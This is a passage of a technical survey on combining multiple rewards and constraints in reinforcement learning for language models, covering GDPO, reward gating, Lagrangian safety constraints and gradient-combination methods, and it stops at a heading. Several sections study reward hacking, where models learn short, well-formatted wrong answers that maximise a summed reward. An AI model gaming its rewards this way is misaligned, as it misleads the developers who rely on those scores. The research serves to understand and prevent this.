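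In the GDPO paper's experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. On a tool-calling test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. It used the correct format in 80.7% of answers with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format.

Mathematics training combined a reward for correctness with one for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.8% on AIME, a hard competition, and 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. GRPO reduced the share of over-long answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO reduced the share further, to 6.5%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%.

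Other groups have found smaller benefits or none. *CONCUR* trained three models on a mixture of four kinds of task, and GDPO's average was below GRPO's for two of the models. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) report that GDPO scored 50.9% on mathematics and 86.9% on tool use, compared with 51.0% and 87.7% for GRPO. Keeping more detail in the advantages doesn't seem to be enough by itself to ensure better results.

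### When the easier reward takes over

Length is a much easier target than correctness. When Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO.

They also tried to protect correctness by lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. They conclude that training often optimizes the easier reward regardless of the weights, although in their own results a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

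In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a sharper collapse when the reward was an equal-weight sum of accuracy, format and length scores. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), raises the weight of a reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. This resembles a softened minimum, since training focuses mostly on the weakest score.

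AMRP raised the average accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model from 37.5% to 60.7%, but format compliance dropped from 94.4% to 70.2% and the length score fell similarly. For an older mathematics model, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6% with almost no drop in the other scores. Adaptive weights can therefore prevent the collapse, but in the first case they led to a different compromise instead of meeting all three requirements.

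### A model with three actions

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains such takeovers with a small mathematical model. A policy chooses among three actions, each with its own logit. The first earns neither reward. The second always earns an easy auxiliary reward, such as brevity, and also earns the primary reward, such as correctness, with probability η. The third targets the primary reward. It earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

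With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the results are:

| Action | Short | Correct | Both | Average of the summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Aim for brevity | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Aim for correctness | 10% | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

The third action is nearly always correct, yet it earns less reward on average than the second, which is nearly always wrong. The difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), or 0.09, which is how often the third action earns nothing when the second would have earned the auxiliary reward.

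The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives a lower score when one of them rises, and gives a higher score for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO keeps increasing the brevity action's probability toward 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof uses exact average updates, not sampled groups.

The most important assumption is that both useful actions achieve joint success equally often, so a bonus for joint success can't change which of them is better. A real model might have a fourth option, a response that is reliably both correct and short, which would then have the highest summed reward. The theorem applies to training before such a response is available, or when none exists.

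The takeover can also be slow. GRPO started with 45% of the probability on the correctness action and 5% on the brevity action, and first made the correctness action more likely. The brevity action then took 10,235 updates to reach 99% probability. With other settings it takes a million, so a training run might end long before it reaches the result the theorem predicts.

### The experiments, and a product that fails at its own goal

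Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
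| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Brevity paid only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Under the first four combined rewards, the model wrote only an answer of about nine tokens, with no working. Its guesses were right often enough to beat the untrained model's pass@4 of 0.076, but it scored far below what the same model could reach when trained on correctness alone.

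A weight of 0.1 on brevity gave no protection here, partly because of how GRPO normalises a group with no correct answers. The rewards in such a group are all either 0 or 0.1, and dividing by their spread gives the short wrong answers the same advantage as if the weight had been 1. On hard problems, most groups have no correct answers early in training. In another test, where the second reward wrongly gave credit for negative answers, the same weights worked on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.616) but failed on a smaller one (0.040).

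The theorem does not cover the minimum. For pass-or-fail rewards, the minimum equals the product, so meeting only one requirement brings no reward. In the three-action model, the minimum rewards both useful actions equally often, so it favors neither. This removes the built-in advantage of brevity but weakens the signal, since a correct answer that is too long gets no more reward than a wrong one.

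The last column shows the resulting loss in joint performance. The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and short, yet training on it produced them 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the gated reward. The model trained on the gated reward therefore scored higher on the minimum than the model trained on the minimum itself. This is strong evidence that the failure was not due to a conflict between correctness and brevity. Guessing was a quick way to get some joint reward, but a model that only guesses produces few long solutions that it could learn to shorten. The gated reward still rewarded correct answers of any length, so the model could learn to solve problems before it learned to solve them briefly.

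Differences between the experiments may explain why the results for separate normalisation seem to contradict those for GDPO. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately but lacks GDPO's final step across the batch. They also used a limit of 200 tokens instead of 4,000, so a correct solution was much less likely to meet it.

Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO either. In the three-action model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO moves to the brevity action when η is below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on where training starts. Separate normalisation can therefore help when the two requirements are often compatible and fail when they rarely are. MO-GRPO's failure is consistent with GDPO's gains over GRPO, but those gains don't show that GDPO would still work under a much harsher limit.

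### Paying the second reward only after the first

The rule in the last row of the table is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). For a primary reward R_P and an auxiliary reward R_A, each 0 or 1, it pays

R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long answer 0.5, and a correct and short answer 1. By a second theorem, GRPO then converges to the correctness action from any start in the three-action model if the primary reward is sometimes achievable (ρ above 0) and η is below 1.

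The gate also worked for writing programs, with one reward for passing every test and another for running quickly. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the equal-weight sum learned to write fast programs that failed the tests, and its pass@4 fell to 0.096. Training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.325, and the gate gave 0.355 with somewhat faster programs.

A gate requires someone to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate this by training the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choosing the one that changes the model's output probabilities least, measured by KL divergence. The idea is that an easily exploited reward pushes the model towards strange new behaviour. The method chose the correctness reward every time, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a sound reward. The method also assumes that one requirement comes first.

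Liu and colleagues also found that giving the length reward only for correct answers (gating) worked better than lowering its weight. On a model with 7 billion parameters, gating raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original model's 85.6%. With gating, changing the length weight had a steady and predictable effect.

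### When every response passes the gate

A gate solves the problem in groups where every answer is wrong, but a similar one remains in groups where every answer is right. All responses in those groups get the same primary reward, so the auxiliary reward alone determines their advantages.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of eight correct answers under GDPO. If one has a length score 0.01 below the others, normalisation gives it −2.47. In a group with four correct answers that have full length scores and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. A trivial difference in length can therefore be penalised more than a wrong answer.

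Their method changes the auxiliary scores as little as possible while meeting two conditions. A response with a higher primary score can't have a lower auxiliary score than another response in its group, and responses with the maximum primary score must have equal auxiliary scores. They trained models on mathematics, coding, following instructions and writing, and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks:

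| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR, default version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

For pass-or-fail tasks such as mathematics, the second condition removes nearly all pressure to shorten correct answers, so the length reward only widens the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Accordingly, the length score for correct mathematics answers fell during training. Much of the gain in mathematics therefore comes from giving up the second requirement.

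Compared with GDPO, dropping the auxiliary rewards raised the smallest Qwen model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. CONCUR scored higher than GDPO on both. When Leng and colleagues used a different judge model to score the writing, the gains were smaller, so part of the improvement may be specific to the judge used in training.

### Giving the primary objective the last word

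Under strict priority, the auxiliary reward would matter only when responses have equal primary scores. If the primary reward is pass-or-fail, a developer can achieve this by making a pass worth more than the maximum total auxiliary reward. Exact ties are rare when primary scores are finely graded, so the auxiliary reward would rarely matter.

Yuan and colleagues propose a softer rule called Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO). It first computes a separate advantage for each reward. If A is the primary advantage, B the auxiliary advantage and α the weight on the latter, the combined advantage is

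- A + αB, if A and B have the same sign or either is zero
- A × [1 − tanh(α|B| / |A|)], if their signs differ

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the square bracket is always positive. For example, a wrong but short answer might have A = −1 and B = 1.5. With α = 1, adding them gives 0.5, which reinforces the wrong answer. PAPO gives about −0.09. GRPO then normalises these values again, which can change their signs, but a response with a negative primary advantage always stays below one with a positive primary advantage.

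In mathematics training with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy and kept 87.6% of its answers within the limit. With GRPO and a plain sum, the figures were 51.0% and 81.2%. The improvement on both objectives shows that the plain sum did not produce the best possible trade-off. However, each AIME test has only 30 questions, so part of the difference may be chance.

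PAPO keeps some auxiliary credit for responses that fail the primary requirement, which Yuan and colleagues see as an advantage over gating. Whether this is an advantage depends on the requirement. Preferring the shorter of two wrong answers to a mathematics problem may do little harm. But Yuan and colleagues also apply the rule with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. Two unsafe answers can then have the same negative primary advantage, and the more helpful one gets the smaller penalty, even though it is the worse answer if a user has asked how to poison someone. A gate gives neither answer any credit for helpfulness.

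### How much risk each rule rewards

For safety, the combination rule also determines when a model should attempt a doubtful request. Suppose that a refusal is always safe and never helpful, while an attempt is always helpful and turns out safe with probability p. The average rewards are:

| Rule | Refusal | Attempt | Attempting pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, h + s | 1 | 1 + p | p is above 0 |
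| Product, hs | 0 | p | p is above 0 |
| Gate, s plus h if safe | 1 | 2p | p is above 50% |
| Strict priority for safety | average safety of 1 | average safety of p | p is 100% |

Multiplying the scores is less strict than it looks. A single failure reduces the reward to zero, but a refusal also receives zero because it is unhelpful. The model therefore does no worse by answering unsafely than by refusing, and an attempt that is safe only 1% of the time has a higher expected reward than a refusal. An equal-weight sum also encourages risky attempts, because the certain gain in helpfulness is at least as large as any loss in safety.

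A developer can set the acceptable risk directly. If the gate gives λ for helpfulness instead of 1, attempting is worthwhile only when p is above 1/(1 + λ), so a bonus of 0.25 requires attempts to be safe more than 80% of the time. A product can set the same threshold if an unsafe answer scores −4 instead of 0, because an attempt then averages p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%.

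## Treating some requirements as constraints

A developer who combines scores has to choose the relative weight of helpfulness and safety, then train a model to see what that choice produces. Deciding how much harm is acceptable is often easier. The developer can set a limit on harm and train for the most helpful model within it, letting the training algorithm find the relative weight.

### The Lagrangian

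Let H(θ) be the model's average helpfulness, C(θ) its average harm and d the limit. The problem is to maximise H(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d. Gradient steps need a single number, and the standard one is the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = H(θ) − λ (C(θ) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. For a given model, if harm is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If harm is within the limit, the lowest value L can take as λ varies is H. The model that maximises this lowest value is therefore the most helpful model within the limit.

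Training looks for it by alternating two updates:

θ ← θ + η (∇H(θ) − λ ∇C(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(θ) − d))

The model's update is an ordinary gradient step on a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and a multiplier λ as the weight on avoiding harm. The multiplier's update raises λ when harm is over the limit and lowers it when harm is under. If harm is 0.15, the limit is 0.05 and the multiplier's step size α is 10, then λ rises by 10 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 1.

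### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier λ keeps rising until harm falls back to the limit, and by then it may be far too high. Suppose a model answers a fraction a of doubtful requests, its helpfulness equals a, and one in five of its answers is harmful. Harm is then 0.2a, so with a harm limit of 0.05 the best model answers a quarter of the requests. The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to a is 1 − 0.2λ, so training makes the model answer fewer requests only while λ is above 5.

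Training starts at a = 0.75 and λ = 0, with a learning rate of 0.01. The first step above raises the multiplier λ to 1, which is still too low, and harm rises slightly to 0.154. After about 30 updates, harm is back at the limit, but λ has reached 21, so the model keeps answering less until it refuses everything. It continues to do so for nearly 30 more updates while λ falls. When the model starts answering again, λ drops to zero and cannot go lower, which limits the next swing. From then on, harm moves between about 0.02 and 0.08, and each cycle takes about 100 updates.

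The average over a cycle is exactly right, but the model at the end of training depends on where in the cycle training stops. The swings persist here because each extra answer adds the same helpfulness. They would shrink if each answer added less than the one before. With a smaller multiplier step, α = 0.1, the multiplier peaks at about 7 instead of 21, but harm stays over the limit for almost 600 updates.

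Violations during training matter little unless people are already talking to the unfinished models, in which case they matter a great deal. For this setting, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that, with high probability, keeps every intermediate model within the limit, including the slightly altered copies it uses to collect feedback.

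### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to training chat models. Raters marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other more often this way (69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

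Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. A loss based only on comparisons leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so they added a term that pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This ties the limit on average cost to the raters' distinction between harmful and safe answers.

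Researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, they attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. According to human judges, helpfulness rose by 364 points and harmlessness by 238 on the Elo scale used for chess players. According to GPT-4, they rose by 245 and 268 points.

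New data and new attacks account for an unknown part of these gains. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier. The best fixed weight might lie between the ones tested, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the multiplier avoids a search for a good weight than that no fixed weight could match it.

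### Holding each reward model to its useful range

A limit can also keep training from raising a reward past the point where it helps. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the words and phrasing of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate evaluation score first rose and then fell. The researchers call this turning point the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the turning points found for each reward separately.

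Their most successful method makes closeness to the original model the main objective and requires each reward to equal its proxy point. The multiplier can therefore become negative, and training then lowers any reward that has exceeded its proxy point. The method did better than PPO with fixed weights, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method depends on locating the proxy points accurately. Locating them took ten preliminary runs, although a search within a single, longer run also gave good results.

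The evaluation score averaged automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human judgement, and the model is tiny by present standards. The lessons about multipliers carry over more easily. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multiplier within a fixed range because noisy measurements made it unstable. They also used little or no momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), because with more momentum the multiplier stayed high long after the model had met the constraint. They add that the standard guarantee for alternating updates covers only the average over training, as in the cycle above, and not the final model.

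### A penalty that grows near the limit

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms*, avoid learning a multiplier. They add a penalty called a logarithmic barrier to the training loss. This is a barrier that the developer puts there on purpose to keep the model within the limit, and has nothing to do with the stretches of worse performance that separate two good models. With one constraint, the penalty and its gradient are

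−μ log(d − C(θ))  and  μ ∇C(θ) / (d − C(θ))

The fraction μ / (d − C) takes the place of λ. It depends only on the present distance from the limit, so no multiplier builds up while harm is too high. Close to the limit and beyond it, a straight line with slope 1/μ replaces the logarithm, because the penalty would otherwise become infinite. Training lowers μ gradually:

| Distance below the limit | Weight on harm, μ = 0.1 | Weight on harm, μ = 0.01 |
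|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 |
| At or over the limit | 10 | 100 |

Late in training, the constraint has almost no effect on a model well within the limit but a strong effect on one that exceeds it. Starting with a tiny μ would make training unstable.

Dhillon and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B. In one experiment, they required the average answer length to lie between two bounds. An equal-weight sum of a reward for length and a reward for brevity is always zero, so it gives no training signal, but all ten models trained with the two limits had average lengths within their bounds. In another experiment, they set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the penalty with a learned multiplier. They found the multiplier extremely sensitive to its learning rate. It also pushed the scores further above the minimums than necessary and left a slightly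 higher loss on the main task, 0.822 to 0.825 against 0.814 to 0.820. That difference is small, since the loss varies by about 0.3 between examples. The penalty method also has no proof of convergence for language models.

### Testing the finished model

All these methods estimate harm from samples, and a model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add an examination at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest, and then computes an upper bound on the average cost over the m prompts it set aside:

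bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs) / √m

The factor t depends on the permitted chance of error, δ, and is about 1.28 when δ is 10%. If the bound is at or below the limit, the program returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 prompts the bound is about −0.06 and the model passes. With 400 it is about 0.03 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence that its true average cost is within the limit.

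To make a pass likely, training sets a stricter requirement than the final test. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay under the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues proved that their method returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. In 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B with δ at 10%, it never returned one. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only 4% of the time. The final test rejected none of the 30 candidates, so the result came from the stricter limit used in training.

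They also compared the method with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 new prompts:

| GPT-4's criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The stricter limit did not reduce helpfulness here, which suggests that the Safe RLHF model was not Pareto-optimal. The difference in harmlessness is about as large as chance could plausibly produce with so few prompts. In a single trial at each of five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

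The guarantee assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the cost model's scores. Dai and colleagues had used a term to tie a cost of zero to the raters' safety labels, but Chittepu and colleagues left it out, so a score of zero need not match the raters' line between safe and unsafe responses.

### Biased scorers and GRPO

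An inaccurate scorer is especially damaging here because the multiplier depends on the estimated level of harm, not just on which answer is worse. If the estimates are 0.04 too low, a limit of 0.05 allows true harm of up to 0.09. If they are 0.06 too high, even a harmless model appears to exceed the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising throughout training.

GRPO can also cancel the multiplier, as it did the low weight on brevity in groups with no correct answers. If training subtracts λ times the harm before normalising, and the responses in a group are equally helpful, raising λ from 1 to 100 leaves their advantages unchanged. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot-control model, normalises reward and cost separately and then applies the multiplier, so the multiplier has its full effect.

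*Safety as a Budget* (2026) corrects both faults in a model that handles images and text. It has people label a few hundred training responses, uses the labels to correct the scorer's estimates, and keeps the multiplier outside the normalisation. Harm on new prompts was 4.8%, against 8.9% under ordinary GRPO, and it was lower in every repeat of the experiment.

### When the multiplier finds the best model

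For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, so maximizing it cannot select a model in a dent of the Pareto front. Suppose the safety score must be at least 0.35, and the choice is between the earlier models P (helpfulness 0.95, safety 0.20), Q (0.70 and 0.35) and V (0.10 and 0.90). Q is the best single model that meets the requirement. But P maximizes h + λ(s − 0.35) when λ is below about 1.21, and V maximizes it when λ is higher, so no multiplier selects Q.

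At λ = 1.21, P and V both have a value of 0.77, while Q has a value of 0.70. The difference of 0.07 is the duality gap, the amount by which the multiplier method's best value exceeds what any allowed model achieves. The gap disappears if a model can behave like P in 79% of its responses and like V in the rest, because that mixture averages 0.35 on safety and 0.77 on helpfulness.

The theorems hold over all possible policies because such mixtures are always available there. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) states that, for reward with a KL penalty, there is no gap if at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin. At the right multiplier, the problem then becomes ordinary training on a weighted sum. The KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each λ. Without it, every share of answers can score the same, as in the doubtful-requests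 example at λ = 5, so the right multiplier alone does not determine which share training should reach.

With that penalty, finding the multiplier λ can take little computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed, solves for λ as a one-dimensional problem, and uses it to pick the best of several sampled answers. The results came close to those of fine-tuning.

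A neural network cannot represent every policy, and changing its parameters for one prompt alters its answers to others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is small for sufficiently flexible networks, but notes that a small gap does not make the problem solvable in every case. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the gap for a language model's parameters and reports that alternating updates often fail to converge. Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) finds one in a small problem where the agent must allow for several possible environments, and the gap closes when only one is possible.

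These theorems compare optimal values but don't describe how to reach them. A model can still get stuck at a local optimum of the Lagrangian when there is no duality gap. Later sections cover methods that look for steps that make no objective worse.

### Crossing a barrier under a rising multiplier

The multiplier changes the surface that training climbs, so training can pass through a region where helpfulness is lower. In the library example with two independent habits, training from (0.1, 0.1) ends at the confident guess. If the developer also counts every reply that doesn't admit ignorance as harmful, harm is 1 − x, where x is the probability of an admission. The slope for x then becomes −0.4 + 1.2y + λ, while the slope for y, the probability of a suggestion, doesn't change.

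With λ = 1, the slope for admitting ignorance starts at +0.72, so x rises. The rating temporarily falls from 0.94 to below 0.84. Once x passes 1/4, the slope for suggestions also turns positive, and once y passes 1/3, admitting ignorance raises the rating even without the multiplier. The multiplier can then return to zero, and training still ends at the combined answer with a rating of 1.5.

This worked because the harm score rewarded one of the two changes that the better answer needs. A limit on insults would have left both slopes negative. The same pressure can also move a model away from good answers. If the multiplier overshoots and the model learns to refuse everything, a later drop in the multiplier may not restore the answers, because a policy gradient cannot reinforce answers that the model no longer samples. The published comparisons cover only finished models, so they do not show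 how often either effect occurs in real training.

### Rare, severe failures

Average harm, like average loss, can hide rare failures. If 9,999 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is about −0.9, which is within a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe, then replaced that requirement with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the original.

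Dhillon and colleagues discuss a compromise, which is to limit the share of answers that violate a threshold. Each answer then counts as 1 if it violates the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so very safe answers can no longer make up for a harmful one. Because that share is an average, the multiplier method works on it unchanged. The limit still treats a mild insult and a working recipe for poison alike if both are over the threshold, so a developer would want a separate, much tighter limit for severe cases.

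The high-confidence test of Chittepu and colleagues protects against an unlucky sample, but it again bounds only the average cost. Their training limit somewhat discourages rare large costs, since these raise the standard deviation, but the test can miss them entirely. If a severe failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 4,000 conversations will contain none about two-thirds of the time. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 test conversations with no severe failures.

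## Choosing updates that improve every objective

With a weighted sum or a multiplier, a training step can worsen one objective if another improves enough. Some methods compute a separate gradient for each objective and combine the gradients into an update that improves every objective, if such an update exists.

Suppose a model has two parameters and is scored on honesty and helpfulness, where higher scores are better. The gradient for honesty is g₁ = (1, 0) and the gradient for helpfulness is g₂ = (−3, 4). A small step in direction d changes each objective at a rate equal to the dot product of d with that objective's gradient. The dot product of g₁ and g₂ is −3, so following either gradient lowers the other objective. This is called a gradient conflict, and the angle between the two gradients is about 127 degrees. Following their sum, (−2, 4), raises helpfulness at a rate of 22 but lowers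 honesty at a rate of 2.

### Three rules for combining gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, takes a weighted average of the gradients and chooses the weights that make the result as short as possible. For two conflicting gradients, the weight on g₁ is

c₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

Here the weight on g₁ is (25 + 3) / 32 = 0.875, which leaves 0.125 for g₂. The update is (0.5, 0.5), and it improves both objectives at a rate of 0.5.

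This update is the point closest to the origin on the line segment from g₁ to g₂. If it lowered honesty, moving along the segment towards g₁ would bring it closer to the origin, so it would not be the closest point. The same argument works for helpfulness and for any number of objectives. Désidéri proved that the shortest average either improves every objective or has length zero, in which case the model is Pareto-critical.

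PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2020), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. This turns g₁ into (0.64, 0.48), which no longer affects helpfulness to first order, and g₂ into (0, 4), which no longer affects honesty to first order. Their sum is (0.64, 4.48). With two objectives, this sum never lowers either one to first order, but the guarantee doesn't extend to three or more, because removing one conflict can bring back another.

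CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, stays close to the average gradient g₀. It chooses the update d that makes the smallest rate of improvement as large as possible, subject to

‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c ‖g₀‖

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how far the update may depart from the average. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average. In the example, g₀ is (−1, 2), and the whole correction goes in the direction of g₁, so the update is (−1 + 2.24c, 2). It improves honesty only if c is above about 0.45. With a smaller c, CAGrad reduces the harm to honesty but doesn't prevent it.

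| Rule | Update | Change in honesty | Change in helpfulness | Weight on g₁ relative to g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (−2, 4) | −2 | 22 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | 0.64 | 16 | 3.6 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (−0.11, 2) | −0.11 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (0.79, 2) | 0.79 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Every update in the table is a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂. Any fixed weighting that counts honesty between 3 and 8.3 times as much as helpfulness would also improve both objectives at this point. Unlike a fixed weighting, the special rules recompute the weights at every step.

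The guarantees hold only for small steps in exactly the computed direction. Most language-model training passes the combined gradient to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step separately for each parameter. If Adam doubled the first entry of MGDA's update, the step would be (1, 0.5), which lowers helpfulness at a rate of 1.

### When one gradient is much shorter

MGDA gives the most weight to the shortest gradient. If helpfulness were almost as good as it could get, g₂ might be a hundred times shorter, at (−0.03, 0.04). MGDA would then put 97% of the weight on g₂, and honesty would improve at a rate of only 0.0015 instead of 0.5.

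*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before applying MGDA. Dividing by the length makes the example's update (0.2, 0.4) whether or not g₂ shrinks. With two objectives, this is the same as scaling both gradients to length 1 and averaging them. The objective with the longer original gradient then improves faster, on the assumption that it has further to go.

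They trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. To save memory, they computed the weights from the gradients of the last layer only, so the guarantee of joint improvement doesn't extend to the other layers. The results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts were:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
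|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO beat plain MGDA on both objectives, though the models that scored the answers were also used in training. The plain-length version also did better in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o. Safe RLHF's low harmlessness score is weak evidence about constrained training in general. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the cost limit, so the multiplier soon fell and harmlessness stopped improving. A stricter limit might have changed the result.

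*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) instead divides each gradient by its loss. A gradient that is small relative to its loss suggests that the objective is still far from its optimum, so that objective gets more weight. This makes sense when all the losses have the same form, as in this paper, where each objective has its own DPO loss.

MGDA-Decoupled computes its weights from rescaled gradients but applies them to the original ones, so it loses MGDA's guarantee that no objective gets worse. For example, if the loss is 1 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, the weights are 0.654 and 0.346, and the update is (−0.38, 1.38). This makes honesty worse, even though another update would improve both objectives.

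The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Vári-Kakas and colleagues fine-tuned two small models. For about 15,000 prompts, GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the highest-rated answer in the dataset. Gemma-2-2b's win rate minus its loss rate was 13.8 percentage points before training, 14.8 after training on an equal-weight sum and 16.0 after training with MGDA-Decoupled. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were −64.1, −60.1 and −59.4. MGDA-Decoupled thus beat the equal-weight sum by 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. The significance tests compared each method only with the starting model.

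The paper also acknowledges that its setting may contain little conflict between objectives, because honesty and truthfulness tend to rise together, all four sets of pairs come from the same answers, and DPO's pull towards the reference model makes the gradients more alike.

### Using advantages instead of gradients

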